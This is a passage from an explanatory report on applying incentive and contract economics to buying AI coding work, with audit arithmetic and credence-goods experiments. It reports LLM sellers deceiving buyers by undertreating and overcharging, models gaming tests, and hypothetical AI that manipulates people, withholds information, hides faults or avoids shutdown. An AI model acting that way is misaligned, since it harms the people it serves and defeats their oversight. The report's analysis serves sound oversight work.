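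Hart and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. The contractor is better if cost cuts hardly affect quality. He is also better if there is little scope for cutting costs and the employee is replaceable, because then his stronger incentive to improve quality outweighs the harm from his cost cuts. The employee is better if the loss of quality is almost as large as the saving, provided that improvements matter little or that he is almost irreplaceable. Costs are always lower under the contractor, but quality can be higher or lower, because he has more reason both to cut costs at the expense of quality and to improve quality.

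Private prisons fit the model fairly well. Their contracts cover food, hygiene and health care in detail, but leave large gaps on the quality of guards and their use of force. Hart cites evidence that private prisons are more violent than public ones. He considers the case for contractors weak in maximum-security prisons and stronger in halfway houses, where violence is a smaller problem and new ideas matter more.

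Hart and colleagues' model may not fit the manager's order, because they assume that no cost cut does more harm than it saves. They mention untrained prison guards as a possible exception, and security flaws are probably another. By skipping a check on who may open a patient's record, an agent might save its supplier a few cents of computing and cost the clinic $5,000. A contractor who is free to make such cuts could leave the clinic much worse off than the zero in the table.

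The model also leaves out competition. Hart and colleagues point out that private supply gives the ideal result if customers can judge quality and many contractors compete at every level of quality, because a contractor who cuts quality then has to accept a lower price. The manager can't judge security, so competition between AI suppliers may bring her lower prices and better screens without making her modules any safer.

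### Approving what one cannot judge

An AI agent is like a contractor if it may settle whatever the order leaves open, and like an employee if it has to ask first. The agent earns nothing from cutting costs, but its supplier may. A supplier that charges a flat fee keeps what it saves by running a smaller AI model or letting the agent do fewer checks. One might conclude from the contractor-employee model that the manager should treat the agent as an employee and insist on approving its changes.

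That conclusion depends on whether the clinic manager can see a loss of quality. Hart and colleagues assume that both parties can see it but can't prove it to an outsider. The employee in the worked case avoids most harmful cuts because the principal would notice the harm and weigh it against the saving, but the clinic manager wouldn't notice it.

Suppose the supplier has to propose every cut to her, she takes each proposal at face value, and they split the saving equally. The supplier then earns half of 2√e and chooses e = 0.25, which happens to be the ideal amount and gives a net gain of 0.50. If the harm were twice as large, the supplier would still choose e = 0.25, and the net gain would be 0.25, compared with 0.31 if she could see the harm. So requiring her approval does some good even when she understands nothing of what she approves, but only because it halves the supplier's profit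 from cutting quality.

The supplier or the agent will often make the cut without proposing it. Code that lacks a security check looks to her like any other code, and she can't insist on approving a change she doesn't know about. The supplier then keeps the whole saving and chooses e = 1, as a contractor would. The net gain is zero in the original case, and the clinic's right of approval has made no difference.

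Theorists have asked whether people who can see the facts need such rights. As Hart explains, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that the parties could write a truth-telling procedure into the contract. One party states a figure, such as its costs, and the other may challenge it. The challenged party is fined and then given an offer that only a liar would accept. If the challenge is wrong, the challenger pays. Hart knows of no contract that works this way, and he takes this as a sign that people are not fully rational. A non-expert couldn't use the procedure anyway, because the challenger has to know the truth to know when to challenge.

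Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) provides a better model of the manager's position. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the model, an agent proposes one of several projects to a principal. If the principal understands the projects, she picks the one that is best for her. Otherwise she approves whatever the agent proposes, because she might do worse by choosing for herself. The agent then has real authority, although the principal keeps formal authority.

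Their formulas also show how much the right to decide is worth. Let p be the chance that the principal comes to understand the options and q the chance that the agent does. Let B be her gain from her best option, and let α be the fraction of B that the agent's favourite option gives her on average. Leaving aside what it costs her to learn, she can expect:

- p × B + (1 − p) × q × α × B if she keeps the right to decide;
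- q × α × B + (1 − q) × p × B if she gives it to the agent.

If p and q stay the same under both arrangements, the difference is p × q × (1 − α) × B. Her right to decide therefore matters only if both of them understand the options and they prefer different ones. Suppose B is $100, the agent understands the options 90% of the time, and its favourite gives her 60% of what she could have had. The right is then worth $36 to a principal who always understands the options, $7.20 to one who understands them a fifth of the time (roughly the manager's rate with flaws), and nothing to one who never does.

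A principal who could understand the options may still lack the time to examine them. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal who oversees too many activities loses control of each, and that she investigates less when a decision is urgent. If she trusts the agent enough, she may approve an urgent proposal without checking it. An AI agent that asks for permission fifty times a day while a programmer waits for the software gives its overseer too many decisions and pressure to make them quickly.

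In this model, the principal can benefit from giving up some control. An agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good projects, so the principal may gain by staying uninformed. This is a concern with human staff, but it is less clear that an AI agent works less hard because someone may reject its proposal. A related effect could be more troublesome, which is that an agent whose aims are far from the principal's may do better by withholding information that would help her judge. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this could matter for AI systems that can manipulate people or resist changes to their rewards, which they call strongly strategic.

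Aghion and Tirole also describe, in a footnote, a case where an uninformed principal still has some power. If one of the options would leave her worse off than doing nothing, she can refuse every proposal until the agent gives her evidence that rules out the harmful one. This works only with hard information, which she can verify once she has it. Similarly, the manager can refuse a change unless the agent supplies proof that she can check, instead of judging for herself whether it looks safe.

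### Rewarding only what one can measure

If the manager can't judge security, rewarding what she can measure, such as the number of modules that pass her tests, can backfire. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how, starting from a debate over whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests cover. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her students the answers to improve her own rating.

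Suppose that an agent divides its effort between two tasks and the principal can measure only one of them. Let B₁ be the value to her of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ the value of a little more effort on the other. Let k be the amount of effort that leaves the unmeasured task when the agent puts one more unit into the measured task. If the measurement is exact and the agent still does some of both tasks, the best reward for a unit of measured effort is:

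B₁ − k × B₂

Suppose an hour of work on visible features is worth $30 to the clinic and an hour on security is worth $50. The best reward for work on features depends on how much time it takes away from security. If it takes none, the best reward is $30 an hour. If each extra hour on features takes 12 minutes from security, the best reward is $20 an hour. At 36 minutes, it is zero, even though the clinic values the features and can measure them perfectly. Beyond that, the clinic would do better to discourage extra work on features. If work on features instead leads the agent to do more work on security, the clinic should reward features at more than $30 an hour.

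Holmstrom and Milgrom use a similar argument to explain why contracts for home renovation seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. They assume a builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides it between speed and attention to detail. The owner can then ask for the mix that suits her. If she offers a bonus for speed, the builder puts all his effort into speed, and the job is worthless to her without attention to detail. She therefore does best with a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

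The model fits some patterns in business. Makers of electronic components tend to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents where they find it hard to measure what each person sells. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically receive no performance pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that strong short-term rewards would make those managers neglect the long-term value of a restaurant they don't own. These comparisons are between existing firms, which may differ in other ways.

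In a programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing two easy tests but not for keeping its code readable, and people then missed more of its errors.

A trained model resembles a builder on a fixed wage in that it will work without a bonus, because earlier training has taught it to follow instructions. But the builder already knows how to do careful work, whereas a model won't learn security if its supplier just reduces the weight of test results in training and puts nothing in their place. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car whose designers can reward speed easily but can reward cooperation with other drivers only unreliably. They suggest that the designers may need to hold back the reward for speed so that the weaker signal about cooperation can have an effect. Holding back a reward in this way requires at least some signal about the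 quality that is hard to measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that prohibitions can partly replace rewards. An employer who can't measure someone's work can forbid other activities. Many offices forbid personal phone calls altogether because a rule limiting them to 2% of the working day would be much harder to enforce. In the model, the employer should forbid more as performance becomes harder to measure. On this view, the rigid rules of bureaucracies are partly a sensible response to work that nobody can measure well.

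### What the manager should put in her order

The manager should specify the terms she can describe in advance and somebody can verify later. Flat prohibitions suit her better than limits or appeals to good judgement. She can forbid the agent to send patient data outside the clinic's systems, to write its own login code instead of using an approved component, or to add outside software that isn't on an approved list. A programmer can quickly check for each of these, or set up the system to prevent them. The order should also name the model doing the work and require notice before the supplier changes it. A supplier may still break such a term if the saving outweighs the likely penalty.

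When she can't describe what she needs, she can specify who will decide whether the work is adequate. A requirement that "the code must be secure" lets the supplier decide what "secure" means. If she instead requires an independent security specialist to decide whether a module is adequate, the standard is still open, but the supplier no longer controls it. She should also specify whose judgement is final, because a general quality standard like the one in Deloitte's contract does not settle a disagreement between experts.

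She should be wary of paying for each module that passes her tests, offering bonuses for early delivery, and choosing between suppliers on speed alone. The tests are still useful as a minimum requirement. Once the work has passed, the agent gains nothing from putting more effort into the tests, whereas a payment that rises with every passed test keeps drawing effort away from everything else. The agent could still neglect security to reach the minimum, so the required tests shouldn't be so demanding that passing them uses up the whole budget.

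Splitting the job can help too. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a principal with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other. The manager could have one agent build the booking screens to tight targets and another write the code that handles logins and patient records, with no bonus for speed. But some security depends on details in every module, and the agent building the screens can still neglect those details to work faster. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge the same limit in factory work, where separating quantity from quality may be impossible.

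For changes that the order doesn't settle, the manager must choose between approval in advance and review afterwards. Aghion and Tirole consider an arrangement in which the agent goes ahead and the principal may stop the project later, at some loss, if she finds it is doing serious harm. This works for the layout of a screen, because the receptionists will notice a bad one and the agent can restore the old version. A change to who can read patient records needs approval in advance, because the manager might never notice the harm and can't undo a leak. She should keep the number of changes that need approval small enough for someone to examine each one properly.

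The specialist should usually review these proposals. If the specialist charges the same $200 for a proposal as for a module and recognises 80% of harmful ones, the review is worth its fee whenever a proposal has more than a 5% chance of introducing a $5,000 flaw. At that level of risk, the manager's own review would prevent only $50 of damage on average. The supplier's staff are a poor substitute even if they have the expertise, because their employer may profit from the cuts they approve.

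If the manager and the specialist both review a proposal, the order matters. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong (2025) in which the reviewer with the highest ratio of errors corrected to new errors introduced makes the final decision. The manager catches 20% of flaws and wrongly rejects 5% of sound work, a ratio of 4. A specialist who catches 80% of flaws and wrongly rejects the same 5% has a ratio of 16. The manager should therefore not overrule the specialist on security, although she may be the better judge of whether the receptionists can use the result.

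## When hidden quality cuts can be deterred

The clinic manager can't see whether the agent's supplier skimps on security, but that matters less if skimping isn't profitable. Economists have worked out when sellers of expert services will treat ignorant buyers honestly out of self-interest, and have tested the theory on students in laboratories and on unsuspecting dentists, mechanics and taxi drivers. A buyer of AI work can arrange some of the necessary conditions, but the hardest is making sure that somebody eventually notices the fault.

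### Why honesty can pay

Dulleck and Kerschbamer model a customer who has either a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment cures only the minor problem, and a costly one cures both. The seller finds out by diagnosis which problem it is. Sellers post their prices beforehand, and customers know what each treatment costs the seller. Under the following conditions, every customer gets the right treatment:

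- Customers are alike, in that they have the same chance of a major problem and value a cure equally.
- A customer stays with the seller after the diagnosis. This is realistic where diagnosis and repair are almost one job, as when a mechanic has to open a gearbox to find the broken part.
- Either the treatment is verifiable, so the seller can't give the cheap one and charge for the costly one, or the seller is liable, which in the model means that it can't give the cheap treatment to someone who needs the costly one. Both may hold.

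Suppose a cure is worth 10 to the customer, the two treatments cost the seller 2 and 6, half of all customers need the costlier one, and diagnosis is free. If the treatment is verifiable, the seller's behaviour depends on its margin on each treatment, which is the price minus the cost.

| Prices (cheap, costly) | Seller's margins | What the seller does | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
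| 6 and 10 | 4 and 4 | Gives each customer the right treatment | 2 |
| 6 and 8 | 4 and 2 | Always gives the cheap treatment | −1 |
| 6 and 11 | 4 and 5 | Always gives the costly treatment | −1 |

With equal margins, the seller has no motive to mislead, and the model assumes that a seller who earns the same either way does the right thing. The customer can't judge the diagnosis, but she can work out from the prices what the seller will want to do, and she stays away if the margins are unequal.

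The seller has its own reason to choose equal margins. Honest treatment creates a value of 6 per customer, because the cure is worth 10 and treatment costs 4 on average. Always giving the costly treatment creates 4, and always giving the cheap one creates 3. A seller without rivals can set prices that let it keep most of this value, so it wants to maximize it. With rivals, the margins stay equal but competition pushes them towards zero.

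If customers can't see which treatment they got, they expect the seller to charge its higher price whichever one it gives, so only that price matters. Suppose the price is 8, and treatment costs the seller 2 for a minor problem and 6 for a major one. The seller then earns 6 on a minor problem and 2 on a major one. It has no reason to give the costly treatment unnecessarily, because that would reduce its profit, and liability stops it from giving too little treatment.

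Garages that charge one hourly rate and a standard number of hours for each job come fairly close to equal margins. But Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit that the theory conflicts with common experience. Few car owners would accept a garage making the same profit on a fuse as on an engine. The article's half-serious advice is to choose an expert with a long queue, who gains little from inventing work. A queue may be a bad sign when the concern is hidden skimping, because a supplier that is short of computing power gains more from every check it leaves out.

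Suppose a carefully checked module for the clinic costs the supplier $80 and a skimped one costs $30. If the fee is $100 for either kind, the supplier earns $50 more by skimping. If it charged $100 for a careful module and $50 for a skimped one, it would earn $20 on both. The manager would then need proof of which kind she had received, such as a trustworthy log of the security checks. She would also need to know the supplier's costs to tell whether the margins were equal, and she probably doesn't know them.

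### What goes wrong when a condition fails

If customers can leave after the diagnosis, sellers may be unable to keep charging a single price for both treatments. Suppose that sellers are liable, that competition has brought the single price down to the average cost of 4, and that each diagnosis now costs the customer 1. A rival offers only the cheap treatment, for 2.50. Customers who try the rival first spend 4.75 on average instead of 5, even though half of them have to go to a second seller. The other sellers are left with the major problems, lose 2 on each, and have to raise their price to 6. Everyone still gets the right treatment, but half of the customers now pay for two diagnoses, so average spending is 5.50 even when competition brings the rival's price down to 2.

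This problem does not arise if the treatment is verifiable, because competing sellers then price each treatment close to its cost, which leaves rivals no room to undercut them.

If customers differ, a seller with market power may treat some of them worse on purpose. Suppose the treatment is verifiable and customers' chances of needing the costly treatment are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With the single price list of 6 and 10, a seller without rivals serves everyone and earns 4 per customer. It can earn 5 by letting customers choose between an honest diagnosis, with treatment priced at 8 or 12, and the costly treatment for a flat 10. Customers with less than a 50% chance of needing the costly treatment choose the diagnosis. They accept the price of 12, which is more than a cure is worth, because they commit before the diagnosis and are more likely to pay 8. The others choose the flat price,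 and a quarter of them get a costly treatment they didn't need.

The worst case is when customers can't verify which treatment they got and the seller isn't liable. The seller then always gives the cheap treatment and charges for the costly one. Customers who foresee this value the treatment at 5, because the cheap one cures half of them. If both sides could earn 1.60 by not trading, customers will pay at most 3.40 and the seller needs at least 3.60, so they don't trade. If a cure is worth enough, customers buy anyway and get the cheap treatment.

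The clinic is close to this last case. It pays a flat fee, has no proof of which checks the supplier ran, and so far has no practical way to hold the supplier liable. Under the model, the supplier would skimp on every module. The manager can deter this by having a specialist look for skimping and by making it expensive for the supplier.

### How much auditing a penalty needs

Let a be the share of modules that a specialist examines, d the chance that the specialist detects skimping in a module that has it, P the penalty for each detection, and s what the supplier saves by skimping on one module. A supplier that cares only about money will not skimp if

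a × d × P ≥ s

In the clinic's case, s is $50 and the specialist catches 80% of flaws. If the penalty is $500, the specialist has to examine 50 / (0.8 × 500), or 12.5% of the modules. If the supplier's contract limits the penalty to a refund of the $100 fee, the share rises to 62.5%.

| Penalty for each flaw found | Share to audit | Modules | Specialist's fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (the fee for the module) | 62.5% | 250 | $50,000 |
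| $500 | 12.5% | 50 | $10,000 |
| $1,000 (the fee for ten modules) | 6.25% | 25 | $5,000 |
| $5,000 (the damage from a flaw) | 1.25% | 5 | $1,000 |

With the $100 cap, the audits cost more than the $40,000 the clinic pays for the whole order. If the penalty were below $62.50, even auditing every module would not deter skimping.

These figures apply only if the supplier can't predict which modules the specialist will examine, and every module the supplier skimps on contains a flaw the specialist might find. If skipping a check leaves a flaw only half the time, the manager needs twice as many audits or twice the penalty. She can avoid this increase if the contract penalises skipping the check itself and the specialist can tell that it was skipped.

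A penalty prevents only flaws that the supplier could have avoided. If all 40 flaws in the order come from skimping, $10,000 of audits and a $500 penalty could save the clinic $200,000. If the supplier was unable to avoid them, the same audits find about 4, and the other 36 still cost the clinic $180,000.

The specialist will sometimes accuse the supplier wrongly. Let f be the chance that an audit leads to a penalty for a carefully made module. Only the difference between d and f gives the supplier a reason to be careful, so the condition becomes:

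a × (d − f) × P ≥ s

If the specialist faults 5% of sound modules, the share to audit at a $500 penalty rises only from 12.5% to 13.3%. But a supplier that never skimps can then expect to pay about $1,300 in undeserved penalties over the whole order, and will probably add this to its price. Raising the penalty and auditing less doesn't reduce that amount, but makes the undeserved penalties rarer and larger, which a small supplier may not survive. Honest mistakes also raise the expected penalties. If a tenth of carefully made modules are still flawed, the specialist faults 12.5% of carefully made modules (f), and the expected penalties come to about $3,700.

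The supplier may also deny responsibility by arguing that the clinic's staff changed the module or that the fault lies in another company's component. If only half of the specialist's correct findings lead to a penalty, d falls from 80% to 40%. The manager then has to audit 25% of the modules if the penalty is $500, and even auditing every module is not enough if it is $100.

Delay makes both problems worse. Suppose the manager skips the audits and instead claims compensation when something goes wrong. If one skimped module in 20 causes an incident that somebody notices before the warranty ends, the penalty has to be at least $1,000, or $2,000 if the clinic can trace only half of the incidents to the supplier. Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain why a longer warranty only partly solves the problem for repairs. The item may break for reasons unrelated to the repair, and an owner with full cover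 has less reason to look after it. The outcome can also be hard to prove. A patient may claim to be in pain in order to sue, and a doctor may claim success knowing that the treatment failed. An audit soon after delivery avoids much of this, because nobody else has had time to change the code.

### A laboratory test

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested the theory on 936 students who played buyers and sellers for money. Each group had four buyers and four sellers and played 16 rounds. Half of the buyers' problems were major. A cure was worth 10 to the buyer, and the treatments cost the seller 2 and 6. Sellers set their own prices, and anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 for the round.

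The experiment had 16 conditions. The experimenters switched verifiability and liability on or off, and did the same with reputation, which meant that buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and competition, which meant that buyers could choose among the four sellers. In theory, either verifiability or liability should have been enough for everyone to trade and get the right treatment. The results without reputation or competition were:

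| | Neither rule | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment, among buyers with a major problem | 53% | 60% | ruled out | ruled out |
| Overtreatment, among buyers with a minor problem | 6% | 5% | 2–3% | 3% |
| Overcharging, where the seller could overcharge | 88% | ruled out | 75% | ruled out |
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Share of the possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |

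Liability made a great difference, and verifiability made almost none. But sellers under liability could not undertreat, so the experiment shows how well a market works when liability is perfect. It doesn't show how sellers respond to a penalty they face only if caught.

Verifiability failed partly because sellers set prices that earned them the same profit on both treatments only about 4% of the time. About 95% of their price lists made the cheap treatment more profitable. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which would have split the gains equally if sellers had been honest.

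Even with equal margins, sellers overtreated 40% of the buyers who had a minor problem. Dulleck and colleagues think some sellers disliked earning less than the buyer. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the seller earns 2 from either treatment. A buyer with a minor problem gains 6 from the cheap treatment but only 2 from the costly one, so an envious seller can overtreat to make their earnings equal without losing any money. An AI supplier may not be envious. Unequal margins are a more likely problem for the clinic, because a flat fee creates them.

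Reputation and competition did not cure undertreatment:

| | Neither | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment, no rule | 53% | 56% | 73% | 64% |
| Undertreatment, verifiability only | 60% | 38% | 53% | 36% |
| Overcharging, no rule | 88% | 62% | 79% | 62% |
| Overcharging, liability only | 75% | 70% | 70% | 66% |
| Overtreatment, verifiability only | 5% | 12% | 13% | 19% |

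Some of these differences may be due to chance. Undertreatment fell most clearly when treatment was verifiable and buyers could both recognise sellers and choose among them. Even then, 36% of buyers with a major problem got too little treatment, down from 60%.

Competition lowered prices by about two units and brought more buyers into the market. Reputation without any rule also made buyers more willing to trade, but sellers undertreated them just as often. In that condition buyers earned 0.75 per round on average, less than half what they would have received for staying out of the market. A principal may therefore come to trust a familiar supplier more without getting better work.

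Even with no rule, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in every round. These sellers were students, though, and their honesty is weak evidence of how language models would behave in the same role, which would need to be tested separately.

### Dentists, mechanics and taxi drivers

Researchers have also studied real sellers, often by sending them undercover customers. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, review this work up to early 2020. In Switzerland, 50 of 180 dentists recommended treatment to a patient who needed none. In an American study of garages, more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. In India, life insurance agents recommended a suitable product as little as 5% of the time.

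These studies give more evidence of overtreatment and overcharging than of skimping, which is harder to test for. A patient sent in with healthy teeth can reveal needless treatment but not neglect. The garage study did also find undertreatment.

Sellers adjust to what the customer seems to know and to who is paying. In Athens, taxi drivers took passengers who said they didn't know the city on detours about twice as long as those for locals. Drivers overcharged 6% of the passengers who seemed to know the fare system and 22% of the foreigners who seemed not to. When passengers said an employer would pay, drivers overcharged them 37% of the time instead of 20%. Austrian computer shops charged about €70 for a repair, and over 80% more when they learned an insurer would cover the bill.

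A little knowledge may not help a customer. Customers of German computer shops who offered a wrong guess about the fault paid twice as much as those who offered no guess, and a correct guess saved them nothing. This suggests that the clinic manager shouldn't tell the supplier where she thinks the security problems are unless a specialist has confirmed her guess.

How a supplier is paid affects whether the buyer should worry about getting too much work or too little. In laboratory experiments that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, medical students gave too much treatment when they earned a fee for each service and too little when they earned a fixed sum for each patient. Likewise, AI suppliers have an incentive to do too much work if they bill by usage and too little if they charge a flat fee.

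When one participant diagnosed and another treated, overtreatment fell by 26% but undertreatment rose by 19%, and the overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The manager should still avoid paying her specialist to repair the flaws the specialist reports, since that would give the specialist a reason to report too many.

The evidence on competition is inconsistent. German garages cheated less where they had more rivals within ten kilometres, but Swiss dentists overtreated just as much where they had more rivals nearby. In one laboratory market, sellers undertreated and overcharged more when they competed on price than when prices were fixed, perhaps because low prices made a good reputation less valuable.

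Reputation had no consistent effect either. American mechanics charged 37% less for the diagnosis when the customer seemed likely to return, but their repairs were no more honest. They seem to have competed for repeat business on the part of the service that customers could judge. An AI supplier could likewise compete on attractive screens and quick replies.

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer conclude that liability is effective under a wider range of assumptions than verifiability, but may be less effective in practice than in theory.

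### When the fault never surfaces

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model assumes that customers notice when they get too little treatment. Liability depends on this, since nobody can claim for an unnoticed failure. Reputation depends on it too. The students bought again in the next round 57% of the time after adequate treatment and 32% of the time after undertreatment.

The clinic may never notice a security flaw, even after patient records have leaked. Dulleck and colleagues mention that some economists use the term credence goods for products whose buyers observe neither what they got nor whether it did them any good, such as tuna caught without harming dolphins or electricity from low-emission plants. The hidden part of AI work is often more like these products than like a car repair, where the owner can at least tell whether the car runs.

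The clinic can't rely on a warranty, payment by results or customer reviews to deter such faults, because each works only when a failure is visible. The chance of detecting these faults is close to zero unless the manager pays somebody to look for them. When nothing prevented it, the students undertreated more than half of the buyers with major problems, even though those buyers always found out. There is no obvious reason to expect sellers to take more care when buyers never find out.

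### Testing the conditions for a given task

Before relying on deterrence, a principal can check the following points. For most of them she needs a few hours of a specialist's time.

| Condition | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Faults of this kind show up in use | Ask a specialist how people discovered the last ten such faults. If specialists or attackers found nearly all of them, assume that ordinary use detects nothing. |
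| The principal can verify what the supplier did | Pick a few checks from the agent's log and have a programmer confirm from independent records that they ran. |
| Careful work is as profitable as quick work | Ask for separate prices with and without the security checks. A supplier that charges the same for both probably earns more from skimping. |
| The saving from skimping is known | Ask two other suppliers what the checks would add to their price, and use the higher figure as s. |
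| The specialist detects skimping and seldom accuses wrongly | Give the specialist some modules with planted flaws and some that a second specialist has already passed. This gives rough values for d and f. |
| The principal can collect the penalty | Read the contract for caps, deadlines and whose judgement is final. Hold back part of the fee until the audit is over. |
| The principal can leave | Get a quote from another supplier for taking over the half-finished work. |
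| The supplier doesn't give less informed customers worse work | Order the same small job twice, once through a software firm and once as a clinic, and have a specialist compare the results without knowing which is which. |

If her estimates make (d − f) × P smaller than s, skimping would be profitable even if she audited every module. She then has to negotiate a larger penalty, or use the specialist's audits only to find flaws and buy only as many as are worth their price for that purpose.

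## Attaching consequences to an AI agent and its supplier

The penalties in the clinic manager's contract fall on the supplier because the coding agent earns no wage that she could withhold. Three other consequences might replace a lost wage. The model can get a lower score in training, a customer can switch to another model, or the company behind the model can lose money through liability or lost business. That company may be the one that trained the model or a deployer, which sells a product built on someone else's model.

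| Consequence | Who controls it | What it changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower score in training | The company that trains the model | How later versions behave | A grader who notices the fault |
| Replacement | The customer or the deployer | Which model does the next job | A fair comparison of the models |
| Liability or lost custom | Customers and courts | What the supplier or deployer earns | Somebody who finds the fault and, for liability, can prove it |

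The manager has the least control over training. She can send the specialist's findings to the supplier, but the supplier decides whether to use them. Training also discourages only those faults that graders notice, and it may make the remaining faults more persuasive.

She can replace the model, but the threat of losing the clinic's business normally won't improve its work, as it might a contractor's. She therefore gains only if the next model is better, which is hard to establish. Suppose 10% of one supplier's modules are flawed and 5% of another's, and a specialist who catches 80% of flaws and never flags a sound module examines 50 from each. The review costs $20,000, and the worse supplier will still look at least as good as the better one about a quarter of the time.

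### When incentives apply to the model itself

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI system weakly strategic if its reward differs from what people want. The system acts to score well even when this leaves people worse off, and people respond by changing the reward. The system needs no plan or awareness of the conflict. A strongly strategic system could openly defend its reward by rewriting it, altering its own hardware, manipulating people or avoiding shutdown.

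For a weakly strategic system, incentive theory is useful mainly to whoever designs the training. Once the model is at work on the clinic's order, a threat to retrain it has no obvious effect. A strongly strategic system might respond to the threat, but possibly by hiding its faults. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people might have to "buy out" such a system, compensating it for accepting a new reward. They also suggest that how readily it asks for human input could reveal its goals, since a system whose goals differ from people's has more to lose from being overruled. They describe both ideas as speculative. The system could also ask often about harmless decisions and never about important ones, so the number of questions proves little.

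Penalties matter mainly to the supplier, which chooses the training, the price and the model. The model itself gains nothing by leaving out a security check and loses nothing when the supplier is fined. But the manager may still need to consider the agent's incentives, because a model may act on incentives that somebody describes to it. If the supplier instructs an agent to maximise profit, the agent might skimp for that reason, even though the profit goes to the supplier.

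### Language models as expert sellers

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested this in a one-round version of the market game students had played in the earlier experiment. The value of a cure, the costs of the two treatments and the mix of problems were the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, played both the sellers and the buyers. Erlei gave the sellers either no stated objective or one of three: to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the total payoff of both.

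In the simulations, every AI buyer traded when there was liability, and none did when there wasn't. Without liability, the sellers charged too much, and the buyers expected them to cheat. Sellers with no objective or a selfish one did intend to cheat.

The other two objectives made sellers more honest, but not under every rule. When buyers could verify the treatment, fairness-minded sellers still planned to undertreat half of the buyers with major problems. Under liability, sellers who maximised the total payoff overcharged 92% of the time, since overcharging moves money from buyer to seller without changing the total.

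About 300 American adults played each role in a human version. Only 15 to 20% of the human sellers overcharged, and about 30% planned to cheat at least one of four buyers. Erlei then had human buyers face AI sellers told to maximise their own payoff. The table shows the share of the maximum possible income that each market achieved. The ranges cover AI sellers given instructions only, records of simulated trades, or records of human trades.

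| Sellers facing human buyers | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| AI | 37–38% | 39–43% | 83–84% |

With no rule, 66% of buyers traded with human sellers and 44 to 50% with AI sellers. With liability, 77 or 78% of buyers traded, whether the sellers were human or AI. But liability did not protect buyers from high prices. Each group of four buyers earned 3.3 less in total from AI sellers with instructions only than from human sellers, while the sellers earned 6.6 more.

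Under verifiability, the AI sellers that had seen records of human trades charged 4 and 8, which gives the same profit on either treatment. Buyers came to them as readily as to human sellers. In theory, equal profits remove the motive to cheat, but these AI sellers undertreated everyone with a major problem. The manager therefore shouldn't treat equal margins as proof that an AI agent will do careful work.

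Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to the model, and most did. When they could choose its objective, a small majority of those who delegated chose fairness or the total payoff over pure self-interest. With no rule, showing buyers the chosen objective cut the share who picked a selfish AI seller from 53 to 11% and raised the share who picked one that maximised the total payoff from 20 to 58%. The market achieved 74% of its possible income instead of 52%. But sellers earned the most, 1.9 each, when the AI was selfish and buyers couldn't see its objective. They earned 1.5 each when they chose the objective and buyers saw it.

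The manager could therefore ask to see the instructions the supplier gives its agent. In the experiment, though, the disclosed objective was always the real one, whereas a supplier could show her one set of instructions and use another.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the AI-only markets with a newer model, GPT-5.1. In one-round markets, every buyer again traded when there was liability. Without liability, trade usually collapsed, except when sellers who maximised the total payoff set very low prices, or when sellers had no stated objective and buyers could verify the treatment.

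They also ran markets of 16 rounds. Prices fell and most buyers entered, but selfish sellers and those with no objective kept cheating. The table compares how often the sellers and the students undertreated major problems in the same four conditions.

| Sellers | No rule | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
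| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

One sentence of instruction had a much larger effect than reputation or verifiability, but sellers who maximised the total payoff lost money without verifiability.

Erlei and Meub also report that, with no rule or reputation, the two groups of cheating AI sellers achieved 47 and 50% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 13% for the students. This comparison is doubtful. If half of all problems are major and sellers undertreat every major one, a trade creates 3 on average instead of 6. Buyers get 1.6 for staying out, so the market can gain at most 1.4 of a possible 4.4, or 32%. The simulated buyers therefore probably had fewer major problems than the students did.

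The AI buyers protected themselves poorly. They chose mainly by price, so each seller who had customers served about three of the four buyers on average, compared with 1.5 among the students. When buyers could recognise selfish sellers from earlier rounds, the four buyers together earned 55 over the 16 rounds, less than the 102 they would have earned by staying out of the market. A manager who lets an AI agent choose her supplier may get a similar result.

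These experiments may overstate how readily a model cheats at work. The instructions told it to play a participant and find a strategy, which probably encouraged selfish play. The models also chose openly between two treatments, whereas a coding agent that leaves out a check may never consider the choice. A manager can easily add a sentence about fairness to an order, but that sentence can't give the agent a skill it lacks. Neither these two studies nor the student experiment shows how sellers would respond to the threat of a penalty.

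### Serving a cheaper model

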